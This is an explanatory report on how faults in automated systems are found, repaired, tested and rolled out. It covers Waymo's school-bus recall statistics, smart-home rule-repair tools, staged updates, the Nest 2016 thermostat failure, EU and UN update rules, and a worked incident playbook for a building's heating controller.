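### Why the counts differ

Waymo reported 12 citations and the school district 19 violations, although both counts end on 14 November 2025.

| Count | Source | Period | What it includes |
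|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo's recall report | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations that Waymo ties to the recalled behaviour |
| 19 | Austin school district | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Every illegal pass it knew of |
| 23 | Austin school district | To 12 January 2026 | The 19, plus the four listed by FOX 7 Austin |
| 24 | Austin school district | To mid-January 2026 | Probably the 23, plus the incident of 14 January |

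According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's period starts on the first day of school. That is more than a month before the first citation in Waymo's count, so some of the other seven violations may have happened before the August release reached most cars. Others may have involved a different fault, such as never stopping at all. The recall covers only cars that stopped or began to stop and then drove on.

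The January totals fit together in the same way. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 for Austin, while School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives 24. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any of those that occurred before 20 August.

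Five of the 19 violations may have involved cars that still had the old software, so they don't prove that the hotfix failed. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD complained that the five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district. But the installation began that day and ended on the 17th, and the last of the five happened no later than the 14th. According to Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025), one of the 19 violations took place while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

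To settle such questions, an operator has to record which software version each device was running at the time of each incident. NHTSA asked Waymo for this information.

### What federal investigators have concluded

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

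This doesn't show that the remedy failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, and a majority can mislead when the periods differ in length. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the roughly 60 school days between the August release and the end of the installation, and 21 in the roughly 170 school days since. Most would have come after the remedy, but the daily rate would have fallen by more than 60 per cent.

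But NHTSA's statement suggests that the public record is incomplete. If the agency counted all 19 of Austin's early cases, there must be at least 20 later ones to make up a majority, and the reports above describe only six in Austin. The others may have happened in other cities, or may be counted because NHTSA's wider definition includes passing a bus that has only begun to extend its arm. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the length of NTSB's investigation at 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so it may not end before 2027.

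Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. Both claims depend on how many stopped buses each group meets. When Waymo's total stood at 19, Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers of all kinds since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's cars were therefore better than average only if they accounted for more than one in 350 of the city's encounters with stopped buses. Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country.

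### How long a fix must run before it counts as proven

Suppose events happen independently at a constant rate of *r* a day. The chance of seeing none in *T* days is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. After *T* days without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*T* a day.

Waymo's 12 citations came within 50 days, a rate of 0.24 a day. Showing a tenfold reduction requires an upper bound on the rate of 0.024 a day, which takes 3 / 0.024 = 125 days without a citation.

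Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported. The update had then been on every car for 18 days. Even with no violations in that time, the upper bound on the violation rate would have been 0.17 a day, so the road record alone could not show that the update had cut violations by more than 30 per cent. Waymo also had its validation results, but the recall report doesn't describe them. The next violation came six days after the announcement.

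The figure of 125 days assumes equal exposure before and after the fix, but calendar days are a poor measure of exposure because school buses don't run at weekends. The 50 days contained 37 weekdays, so the rate was 0.32 citations per school day, ignoring holidays. At that rate, showing a tenfold reduction would take about 93 school days without a citation. With four weeks of holidays, a count that began on 17 November 2025 would have ended in late April.

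Fleet size also matters. Twice as many cars on the same kind of routes would meet twice as many buses, which would halve the wait. If the cars started avoiding schools, a clean record would be weak evidence that the software had improved. Counting encounters with stopped buses accounts for changes in both fleet size and routes, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that count for every vehicle.

Comparing violations before and after a fix also requires detection to stay constant. All of Austin's school buses have had stop-arm cameras since 2016, but Koopman says reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching the car in the act. The comparison still holds if half of all violations go unseen both before and after the fix, but if people stop looking, the fix appears to work whether or not it does. Late reports similarly make the most recent days appear to have fewer violations than they did. The Austin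 district, for example, learned only after 18 November of three violations that had happened by the 14th.

The old rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were only 0.16 a day, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of 12 or more citations in 50 days, and showing a tenfold reduction would take about 188 clean days. If one violation occurs, the bound becomes 4.7/*T*, which raises the original 125 days to about 198.

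By mid-January, it was impossible to tell from the Austin record whether the hotfix had helped at all. This assumes about 62 school days up to 14 November, with 19 violations from any cause, and 26 school days from the end of the installation to 14 January, with five violations. At the earlier rate, the later period would have had eight violations. Even if the rate had not changed, there would have been about a 19 per cent chance of seeing five or fewer.

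Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March is stronger evidence. If the last citation was for the 25 March incident, about 100 school days had passed without one by early November. That puts the upper bound at 0.03 citations per school day, roughly a tenth of the old rate. However, the claim is the company's own, and it covers citations rather than the incidents that NHTSA counts.

### Repairing home automation rules by stating what must hold

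Home users who repair a rule have no fleet to collect statistics from, so some tools check the repair by logic instead. An early one was AutoTap, which Zhang, He and colleagues published in 2019. Its user doesn't edit the rules but states a property that the home must always have, such as "the heater is never on while the window is open". AutoTap translates this into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

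G ¬(heater on ∧ window open)

The G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A program can then list the home's possible states and follow the rules from one to the next. With one heater and one window there are four states, and only "heater on, window open" breaks the property. The home can enter that state if the window opens while the heater is running or if the heater starts while the window is open. To repair the rules, the program blocks both paths by adding a rule that turns the heater off when the window opens and adding the condition "if the window is closed" to the rule that starts the heater.

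In a user study, Zhang and colleagues found that novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they stated properties than when they wrote rules. But a repair can satisfy a property and still be useless. For example, a heater that never runs satisfies the property above. If the tenant adds "when the room is cold, the heater eventually comes on", no set of rules can satisfy both properties while the window sensor is stuck on "open". She then has to make a small re-alignment by deciding which property matters more.

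SHACR, the tool that uses a map of devices and physical effects to find conflicts, also proposes repairs. Marghalani and colleagues describe a cycle of four steps:

1. **Scan:** The program searches the map for paths on which one rule interferes with another.
2. **Explain:** It shows the resident the devices and rules on that path.
3. **Repair:** A language model proposes a change from a limited set of permitted actions, and nothing happens until the resident approves it on a dashboard.
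4. **Validate:** The program searches the updated map again to check that the conflict has gone.

In the apartment where the robot vacuum unlocked the door, the program could check that a proposed change breaks the path from the vacuum to the lock. Limiting the permitted actions keeps the language model from inventing a device or reconfiguring the whole home. But the program checks the change only against its map of the apartment. If the map omits a second route to the lock, the repair passes and the door can still open. Deleting the door rule would also pass, even if the resident relies on it every afternoon.

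SHACR's best F1 score, 0.95, measures how well it identifies conflicts, not how often its repairs work. Worked examples raised the score to that level but barely helped the same language model without the map, which suggests that the physical information mattered more than the prompting.

*SmartHomeSecure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the text files where Home Assistant users write their rules. The first version passed each faulty file straight to a language model, which made up fixes. In the current version, ordinary code finds the errors and corrects the routine ones. For the rest, it gives the model the structure the file must follow and asks for the smallest change.

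They tested it on 100 real files into which they had inserted errors by hand. Three of the four language models they tried detected every error, and each model repaired between 87 and 93 of the files. They checked the successful repairs by hand and found none that were wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, with no wrong repairs in 93, the true share could still be as high as 3/93, or about 3 per cent.

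The inserted errors were all syntax errors, such as bad indentation or missing quotation marks. These are common in practice, and repairing a file so that it loads helps someone who is stuck. But a file that loads can still contain a rule that unlocks the door for a vacuum cleaner. The test did not cover such rules, and to fix them the tool would need information about what the resident wanted.

### Turning an incident into a regression test

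A regression test checks that something which once worked, or which engineers have repaired, still works in a new version. Each incident can supply one. For a car that drove past a school bus, engineers could build it like this:

1. Save the recorded scene and the software version.
2. Write down the required result: the car stays still until the stop arm folds back.
3. Run the faulty version and confirm that it fails.
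4. Run the repaired version and confirm that it passes.
5. Vary the scene, and run the whole set before every release.

Teams in a hurry tend to skip step 3, but if the faulty version passes a test, that test could not have caught the fault. The engineers also need a simulator for the seconds after the repaired car's behavior diverges from the recording, because the recorded car drove on and the repaired one should not.

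A test's required result should describe what happens on the street, such as "the car stays still", because that remains valid under any software design. A test that checks a value inside the software, such as "the estimated chance of blocking the bus stays below 0.5", becomes meaningless when someone redesigns the predictions, as Waymo did in August 2025.

Testing one scene is too narrow, since a car might pass the test and still fail with another make of bus. Combining three approach directions (behind the bus, oncoming and from a side street, as in Atlanta), four light patterns, two bus models, and day or dusk gives 48 scenes. Waymo told an Austin television station that it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns, and that data could be used to build these scenes. Testing the driving software alone would still have missed the violation of 12 January.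 Catching it would have required testing the remote assistants on recorded scenes with known right answers.

The housing association can do the same with a model of its building, simulating a night at −15 °C with a north wind and requiring every flat to stay above 16 °C. The controller with the averaging rule fails, and the one with a minimum for each flat should pass. If that one fails too, the radiators are probably too small, and no software change will be enough.

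Re-alignment can make old tests wrong. If an existing test requires the controller to use as little gas as the average target allows, the repaired controller may fail it. Someone then has to change the test and record why. Otherwise a later engineer may mistake the new behaviour for a fault and restore the old behaviour.

### Why retraining can break what worked

In ordinary code, an engineer can often change one rule without affecting the others. A learned model stores all its behaviour in the same set of numbers, so training it on new cases can alter its answers to old ones. When those answers get much worse, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

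A very small model might decide how early to start the heating by multiplying the number of degrees a flat must gain by a single learned number, *a*. South-facing flats need 3 minutes per degree, so the model has learned *a* = 3 and starts the heating 30 minutes early for a 10-degree rise. North-facing flats need 6 minutes per degree and are still cold at breakfast. If engineers retrain the model only on complaints from the north-facing flats, *a* becomes 6. Those flats are then warm on time, but the heating in south-facing flats starts 30 minutes too early for the same 10-degree rise.

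The usual precaution is to mix the old cases in with the new. With eight south-facing flats and two north-facing ones, the best compromise is *a* = 3.6, which gives the north-facing flats 36 minutes when they need 60. The remedy here is to include the direction each flat faces in the model's input, so that it can learn a separate *a* for each direction. Large networks have far more capacity to treat different cases separately, but nobody can tell from their learned parameters whether they do.

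A retrained model can be right more often overall and still fail in cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose a retrained driving model makes the right decision in 98.5 per cent of 10,000 recorded scenes, up from 98.0 per cent, so that wrong decisions fall from 200 to 150. The new model could have corrected 50 errors and added none, or corrected 120 and added 70. Engineers can tell only by comparing the two models scene by scene. They should review any new errors before the release, in case some are dangerous, such as a wrong decision near a stopped school bus.

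Engineers also need to divide the recorded incidents between training and testing. If they train the model on all of them, it may pass every test because it has memorized those recordings. Holding some back makes the test fairer, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of a danger that is already rare.

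## Maintaining and upgrading the system

A repaired controller that passes its tests still has to be installed in every building, and the installation can cause a new incident. For example, a software upgrade made Waymo's cars pass school buses. An operator that never updates avoids this risk but keeps every known bug and security hole.

### From inventory to wide release

Suppose a maker has 50,000 heating controllers in use and wants to install a new version. A careful upgrade runs like this:

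1. Staff list every controller with its location, circuit board, software version and boiler type.
2. They back up the settings and the old program, then restore one backup on a spare controller to check that it works.
3. They run the new version on a test bench, with a real valve and simulated weather, and repeat the tests from earlier incidents.
4. They install it in a small first group of homes.
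5. They wait, and compare these homes with others that still run the old version.
6. They release it to larger groups, with a pause after each.
7. At every pause, they decide whether to continue, hold or go back.

Steps 4 to 6 are a staged rollout, which releases an update to a small share of devices first and extends it to more only if those devices work properly. The bench test catches faults that happen every time, and the first group of devices is meant to catch faults that depend on conditions in real homes that nobody thought to include in the test.

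Deciding when to stop a rollout is easier if staff write the rule beforehand. Suppose one controller in 1,000 normally goes offline each week, and the maker first sends an update to 1,000 controllers. A rule that stops the rollout at four failures in a week would have about a 2 per cent chance of halting a harmless update in any given week. If the update quadruples the failure rate, the rule has a 57 per cent chance of stopping it in the first week and an 81 per cent chance of doing so within two. A lower limit would catch more bad updates but also stop more good ones. Stopping a good update is usually acceptable, because a pause does little harm unless the update closes a security hole. Some failures should stop a rollout the first time they occur, such as a home losing all its heating because of the update.

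### What a first group can reveal

Suppose a fault strikes a share *p* of devices, and the maker picks a first group of *n* devices at random. Each device has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the fault. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Size of first group | Fault in 1 of 500 devices | Fault in 1 of 5,000 devices |
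|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 500 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 26% |

A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/*p* devices. The formula also assumes that somebody notices each failure. If owners report only half of them and the maker has no other way to detect the rest, the 86 per cent chance falls to 63 per cent.

The calculation fails for faults that appear late. If a fault takes 14 days to develop and the maker widens the release after seven, the chance of seeing it in time is zero, whether the first group has 1,000 homes or 10,000.

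The first group of devices to get an update may not reveal faults that occur only in rare conditions or on rare equipment. A test in May can't reveal a fault that occurs only below −10 °C. A group made up of the maker's own employees may have no old boilers. If 5 per cent of controllers have a newer circuit board, even a random group of 20 has about a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them. The maker can avoid these equipment gaps by using its inventory to put a few of each board and boiler type in the first group.

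Staging can still help with a late fault by giving the maker a warning. Suppose the maker updates 1,000 homes on day 0, 10,000 on day 3 and the remaining 39,000 on day 7, and the update shuts down one controller in 500 exactly 14 days after installation. The first two homes lose their heating on day 14, when all 50,000 controllers already have the bad version. Without a repair, about 20 more would follow on day 17 and 78 on day 21. The maker therefore has between three and seven days to recognise the fault from two cases and repair the rest remotely. If it had waited three weeks before widening the release, only the two homes would have been at risk, but the other 49,000 would have waited three weeks for whatever the update fixed.

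A fault triggered by a calendar date or a cold snap hits every affected home at once, so there are no early failures to warn staff. Staff have to reproduce these conditions on the test bench before the first home gets the update. They can set the bench's clock forward, simulate a hard winter and leave a controller running for a month.

### The Nest thermostat failure of January 2016

In late 2015, Nest, which makes internet-connected thermostats, released a software update with a bug that drained the thermostat's battery until the device shut down. The bug left some customers without heating in January 2016. Matt Rogers, a co-founder of Nest, said it "didn't show up for about two weeks", according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup*.

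Sources give different release dates for version 5.1.3 of the Nest thermostat software. The Register and 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) place it in December, but Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* dates it to 17 November. Both could be right, since some updates take weeks to reach every thermostat. The next version, 5.1.5, came out on 10 December. According to an older copy of Google's list, this version went first to European thermostats and a limited number in the United States and Canada, then to everyone else in January.

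Sophos' *Nest smart thermostat glitch leaves cold feet and steaming mad customers* (2016) reported that, according to Nest, the fault affected some devices with version 5.1.3 "or later". Some of the failures may therefore have come from 5.1.5, in which case a limited first release didn't prevent them. A one-week wait would have been too short for either version. Fortune (2016) says only second-generation models failed, while 9to5Google says all three generations did.

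Version 5.1.3 was a large change to release at the start of winter. According to Google, it included a new thermal model and new control algorithms for heating and cooling. When one release changes so much, engineers have more places to look for a fault, and customers can't install one part without the rest. Releasing it in spring would have made a dead thermostat less dangerous, but any fault that depends on cold weather would not have appeared until months later.

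Recovery took up to nine steps. Owners might have to restart the thermostat, take it off the wall and charge it by USB cable for about an hour. Nobody could do this in an empty house, and some owners feared burst pipes. Nest said it had fixed the problem for 99.5 per cent of customers. If that is a share of all customers, 500 in every 100,000 still had the problem. On 21 January Nest released version 5.1.7, which further improved slow or unresponsive devices, but a thermostat with a flat battery can't download an update until someone charges it.

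A maker can sometimes predict a late failure if it measures the right thing. Suppose a thermostat's battery normally stays at 3.9 volts and the device shuts down at 3.6. A bug that drains 0.02 volts a day shuts it down after 15 days, but the battery has already lost 0.1 volts after five. If only two thermostats in a first group of 1,000 are losing charge, the group's average barely changes, so the software has to check each device's trend.

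### Why industrial sites patch slowly

A patch is a software change that fixes a fault or closes a security hole. Phones often install one overnight, but a power station or waterworks may wait months, mostly for reasons other than neglect.

Many plants run day and night, and a patch may need a restart. Action1's *OT Patch Management* reports that some plants have only one or two planned maintenance periods a year. Their equipment may have run for 15 or 20 years on an operating system that its maker no longer supports, so there may be no patch. Action1 sells patching software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but its description fits equipment built to run continuously.

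The plant also needs the vendor's approval, because a patch for the operating system can break the control software that runs on it. Even a small, approved patch can lead to an unplanned plant shutdown. Verve Industrial's *OT Patch Management* describes how updating a vendor's engineering software can force updates to the controllers and their input and output cards. Engineers can't use the software to work on the controllers until those updates are complete, and completing them may require an outage.

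OT Security Notes (2026) recommends testing every patch in a laboratory, checking it with the vendor, making a full backup and installing it only during a planned outage. This is the same sequence as the heating upgrade, except that a plant with one control system has no small group to upgrade first. The plant therefore depends more on laboratory testing, and differences between the laboratory and the plant matter more.

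### The risk of updating against the risk of waiting

Suppose a plant receives a patch for a security hole. Installing it untested carries a 5 per cent chance of a stoppage that costs £100,000. Four weeks of testing would lower that chance to 1 per cent, which would save £4,000 on average.

During those four weeks, an attacker might use the hole and cause £500,000 of damage. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a week, waiting costs £2,000 on average, so the plant should test first. If attackers begin using the same hole elsewhere and the chance rises to 1 per cent a week, waiting costs £20,000 on average, so the plant should install the patch at once.

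The plant can also block the network route to the vulnerable machine while it tests the patch. If this removes 90 per cent of the higher risk, the cost of waiting four weeks falls back to £2,000 and testing is worthwhile. The block may cut off something that staff need, so it needs testing too, but it is usually easier to undo than a patch.

The same calculation applies to waiting for a planned outage. If the next one is 22 weeks after the tests, the extra wait costs £11,000 at the lower risk and £110,000 at the higher risk. A special shutdown costs £50,000, so it is cheaper than waiting only at the higher risk.

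No operator knows the weekly chance of an attack this precisely, but staff can calculate the threshold at which their decision would change. In this example, it is 0.2 per cent a week for the four weeks of testing. They then only have to judge whether the actual chance is clearly above or below that threshold. If an attack could injure people, the threshold should be lower.

### How smart-home users regard updates

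At home, the resident usually has to accept an update or trust that it happened. Julie Haney and Susanne Furman of NIST interviewed 40 smart-home users in 2019. Their paper, *Smart Home Updates* (2020), reports that many didn't know whether their devices were updating. Some heard nothing about updates and assumed they were automatic. Others confused an update to the phone app with one to the device, so they could have had a current app and an outdated door lock.

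Only five of the 40 participants mentioned security when they talked about updates. Several worried that an update would break something or erase their settings, and one often had to reset his televisions after failed updates. The researchers suggested that makers explain what each update is for and let users return to the old version. The participants were mostly well educated and lived in one prosperous US city region, so the general public may be more confused than they were.

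In April 2021, Haney and Furman surveyed 412 US users who had smart home devices in at least two categories. *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices* (Haney and Furman, 2022) reports that updates were considered important by 85 per cent of thermostat owners, 90 per cent of owners of security devices such as cameras and locks, and 77 per cent of lighting owners. A later paper on the survey (Haney and Furman, 2023) adds that users also saw updates as urgent, but that devices often don't update the way their owners would prefer.

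These are stated opinions, and agreeing that updates are important takes no effort. The answers still suggest that most owners who leave a device outdated don't object to updates themselves. A maker could help these owners with a short message after each update that gives the new version, what changed and how to undo it.

In a separate survey of 401 users, owners of every type of device wanted manufacturers to take more responsibility for security (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions*). The answers date from February 2022, so they may not reflect current views.

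### Drift, revalidation and retraining

A learned model can get worse without any change to its software. CISA and its partners explain that a model loses accuracy when its input differs from its training data, and warn that changes to the physical process can cause this. For example, if a block of flats gets new windows, a model that learned how quickly the rooms cooled with the old ones will start the heating too early.

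The agencies advise operators to validate their models regularly. Revalidation means repeating the kind of test that the model passed before it went into service. For the block, staff could compare predicted and measured temperatures every autumn and after a new boiler, new sensors or building work. They need to set an error limit in advance, and it should apply to each flat, because the block's average can hide large errors in a couple of flats. If a flat's average error was 0.4 °C when the model went into service, they might investigate if it reached 0.7 °C.

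A larger error may come from a faulty sensor rather than the model. Suppose a thermometer has begun to read 1 °C too high. Retraining the model on its readings would make the error disappear from the report, but the flat would stay a degree too cold. Staff should check the thermometer against a portable one before retraining the model.

Retraining changes how the system behaves, so it needs the same steps as any other release. The operator gives the new model a version number, saves the data and code that produced it, runs the existing regression tests and keeps the previous model. The operator can then run the new model in shadow mode, where it receives live data and makes predictions but controls nothing. If its predictions stay accurate for a few weeks, the operator installs it in a few flats first, because shadow mode can't show how the rooms would respond to the new model's commands.

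A controller that retrains itself every night skips all of this. It also produces a slightly different model in every building, so a successful test in one building is little evidence that the models in the others will work. One remedy is to let the controller collect data every night but put a retrained model into service only once a month, after it has passed the tests.

CISA and its partners suggest contract terms that require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or act wrongly, and that let the operator switch AI features off. The housing association would also benefit from a term requiring notice before the vendor retrains or replaces the model. Without that notice, the autumn check may be testing a model that is no longer running.

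### Recommissioning building controls

Commissioning checks that a building's heating, cooling and ventilation work as designed when it opens. Recommissioning repeats the check years later, which is necessary because controls drift from their design through ordinary use. For example, a caretaker may set a pump to run all night during a cold spell and forget to change it back, a valve may stick half open, or an office may become a nursery but keep its old schedule.

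An engineer compares each sensor with a reference instrument, moves each valve through its full range and looks for manual overrides that are no longer needed. The engineer also asks how people now use the rooms, because restoring the original settings without asking can undo a later repair. If the design documents still specify an average of 18 °C across the block, an engineer who follows them could bring back the rule that left two flats cold.

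To see whether the savings last, the operator has to allow for the weather. Heating degree days measure how cold a period was. Each day counts for the number of degrees by which its average temperature falls below a base, such as 15.5 °C. A day that averages 5.5 °C therefore adds 10 degree days. The figures below are invented:

| Year | Energy for heating (kWh) | Degree days | kWh per degree day | Saving |
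|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recommissioning | 100,000 | 2,500 | 40 | |
| First year after | 81,600 | 2,400 | 34 | 15% |
| Third year after | 93,600 | 2,600 | 36 | 10% |

Two thirds of the saving remained in the third year. The raw energy figures would have shown a much smaller saving because that winter was colder. The lost third amounts to 5,000 kWh in a year with 2,500 degree days, or £350 at 7p per kWh. That may not pay for another full recommissioning, but it justifies spending an hour looking for overrides that have returned.

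Energy data alone can't show whether the work succeeded, since a controller can also save gas by leaving flats cold. The operator should check the lowest temperature in each flat over the same three years.

### When the vendor ends support

When a vendor ends support, newly discovered security holes and bugs go unfixed. How much of the device still works depends on how it was built. A thermostat that stores its schedule in its own memory will keep heating the flat, while one that needs the vendor's server for every command may stop working when the server shuts down.

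Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat on 25 October 2025, about 14 and 13 years after their US launches. Owners can still set temperatures and schedules on the device itself but can no longer control it from the phone app. This is an inconvenience for a homeowner who is at home, but a landlord who monitored 200 flats through the app would lose the only warning that a flat was cold.

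In the 2021 survey, 44 per cent of thermostat owners worried that the manufacturer would eventually stop supporting their devices. If it did, 36 per cent would replace the thermostat eventually but not right away, so many unsupported devices would stay in use for some time. Haney and Furman found that 11 to 20 per cent of owners would do nothing, depending on the type of device. Owners of sensors such as smoke and leak detectors most often chose to replace them as soon as possible (40 per cent).

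An owner who can't replace an unsupported device immediately can disconnect it from the internet, if it works without a connection, or put it on a separate network. Sometimes another company or a group of volunteers offers replacement software, but the owner then depends on their skill and may lose safety certification. A large operator should record each device's end-of-support date in its inventory. An operator with 1,000 controllers whose support ends in ten years can then replace 100 a year instead of all at once.

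Before buying, the operator should ask whether the heating works without the vendor's server, whether staff can export the settings, and who can sign software if the vendor closes. Owners of the Hue Bridge Pro discovered the consequences of its missing backup feature only when their bridges failed.

### UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, which shows that it has a system for managing updates. It must be able to do the following:

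- identify the software and hardware versions in approved vehicle systems
- find which vehicles an update is for and confirm that it is compatible with their configuration
- assess whether the update affects safety or anything that regulators approved, and get the approval extended where necessary
- protect updates from tampering

The regulation sets additional rules for over-the-air updates. The vehicle must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. If updating while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the vehicle during the installation. Users must be told beforehand what the update changes and how long it will take, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

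These duties would catch an update that doesn't fit the car or stops halfway. They would not reliably catch an update that installs correctly but worsens the car's driving decisions, because the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to update a first group of cars and wait before updating the rest. It also doesn't set a minimum number of years for which manufacturers must supply updates. The regulation doesn't bind Waymo's US fleet because the United States hasn't joined the underlying agreement.

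### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to another device or a network, including thermostats, lighting hubs and heating controllers. It exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules. The Act has required makers to report security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027.

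The reporting duty also covers older products. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

From December 2027, a maker must deal with security holes throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. Security updates must generally be free, and each must remain available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Where technically feasible, the maker must provide security updates separately from new features. With an update like Nest's version 5.1.3, an owner could then install a security fix without also getting a new heating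 algorithm in midwinter.

The Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where they suit the product, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude from this requirement products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A waterworks can therefore continue to test patches before installing them.

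The duty to supply updates covers only security, so a maker doesn't have to repair a battery bug that no attacker could use or an automation rule that leaves two flats cold. The duty also doesn't require a staged rollout, so a maker could comply and still send a faulty security fix to every home on the same day.

Makers must also tell buyers the month and year in which support ends, but people may misread that date. Haney and Furman cite an Australian government survey of 6,000 people about labels showing when security updates end. A third thought the label extended the warranty, and 20 per cent thought the device would stop working on that date. A label that reads "Security updates until June 2033. The heating will still work after that" would correct the second mistake, provided the maker has built the controller to keep working after updates end.

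## Writing and rehearsing the playbook

A playbook sets out in advance who may switch off a heating controller and what to tell the tenants, because an engineer on call at 3 a.m. has no time to work this out.

The example here is an invented building of 200 flats. The landlord, a housing association, pays a maintenance company (the operator) to run the heating. A vendor supplied the controller, a learned model that predicts how much heat each flat needs and sets the radiator valves. On some cold nights it leaves a few flats cold. Each flat also has a plain thermostat that can take over as the fallback.

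### Roles and severity levels

Four parties share the work:

- **The incident lead** works for the operator, runs the response, and alone decides when the controller may take over again.
- **The process engineer** knows the boilers and valves, can switch flats to thermostats, and later looks for the cause.
- **The vendor** supplies logs, model versions and repairs, but gives no orders during an incident.
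- **The resident liaison** works for the landlord, sends the messages, and keeps a list of residents who have asked for extra help.

On a quiet night, one person can be both lead and engineer. The liaison should be someone else, because an engineer who is busy with a valve can't also answer the phone.

The severity level determines whom to wake:

| Level | Condition | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
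| 1 | One to four flats below 17.5 °C, none below 16 °C | Engineer |
| 2 | Any flat below 16 °C, or five or more below 17.5 °C | Engineer, incident lead and liaison |
| 3 | Any flat below 12 °C, 20 or more below 16 °C, or a resident at medical risk in a flat below 16 °C | All of them, plus the vendor and the landlord's duty manager |

The 17.5 °C limit comes from the earlier calculation that, on a night at −10 °C, a thermostat had to take over at 17.3 °C to keep a flat above 16 °C. The limits apply only where the tenant has chosen 18 °C or more, so turning a flat down for a holiday doesn't wake anyone. EPRI recommends grading incidents by their effects on safety, the public and the business, by how recoverable they are, and by what further effects they might have. It also recommends that staff keep checking whether to raise the level. In this building anyone may raise the level, but only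 the lead may lower it.

### The worked playbook

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Time limit | Message to residents | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect the flat | An hourly check reads below 17.5 °C, or a tenant reports the cold | Nobody (automatic), or the engineer after a call | Put that flat on its thermostat | 5 minutes | "Your heating may have a fault. Your own thermostat now controls it. Call this number if you are cold" | The thermostat has control |
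| 2. Confirm | Step 1 has happened | Engineer | Check a second thermometer and the radiator pipe, or ring the tenant; set the level | 30 minutes | "We are checking your heating and will update you by 2 a.m." | The level is set, or the alarm proves false |
| 3. Help residents | Level 2 or 3 | Incident lead | Deliver heaters; offer a warm room to anyone at risk | 1 hour | "A heater will reach you by 3 a.m. Tell us if anyone at home is ill, elderly or very young" | Someone has spoken to every affected household |
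| 4. Switch the building | Five flats below 17.5 °C, or level 3 | Engineer | Put all 200 flats on thermostats; leave the controller powered but disconnected | 15 minutes | "Every flat is now on its own thermostat. Turn the dial to set yours" | No flat has cooled for two hours |
| 5. Find the cause | The flats are safe | Engineer, with the vendor's help | Copy the logs and the model; list the causes; replay the night | 2 working days for a first finding | "We don't know the cause yet. Next update: Wednesday, 5 p.m." | A replay reproduces the cold flats |
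| 6. Repair | The team has tested a cause | Incident lead, plus the landlord if any tenant would lose heat | Restore an earlier model or change its goal | 10 working days | "This is what went wrong and what we are changing" | The faulty version fails a simulated frost and the repaired one passes |
| 7. Return | The repair has passed | Incident lead | Put 10 flats back on the controller, then the rest | At least 7 nights with 10 flats | "Your flat returns to automatic control on Monday. Press 'manual' to opt out" | No unexplained reading below 17.5 °C |
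| 8. Close | All the flats are back, except those that opted out | Incident lead and landlord | Update the playbook and the tests; pay tenants' heater costs | After 30 nights below freezing | "We have closed this incident. Tell us if your flat gets cold again" | The reopening rule now applies |

Steps 3 and 4 run at the same time. If step 5 finds no cause, the building stays on thermostats and the landlord decides whether to keep the controller.

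EPRI points out that a playbook must also fit the building's other emergency plans. The fire plan may forbid some types of heater, and the wiring limits how many can run. Twenty 2 kW heaters draw 40 kW, which the wiring may carry, but 200 would draw 400 kW. EPRI also advises keeping copies on site that can be read without a network connection. Here, that means a printed playbook in the boiler room with the phone numbers on its first page. The operator can't write a playbook for every possible fault, so it should start with the faults that could hurt someone.

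### When to reopen a closed incident

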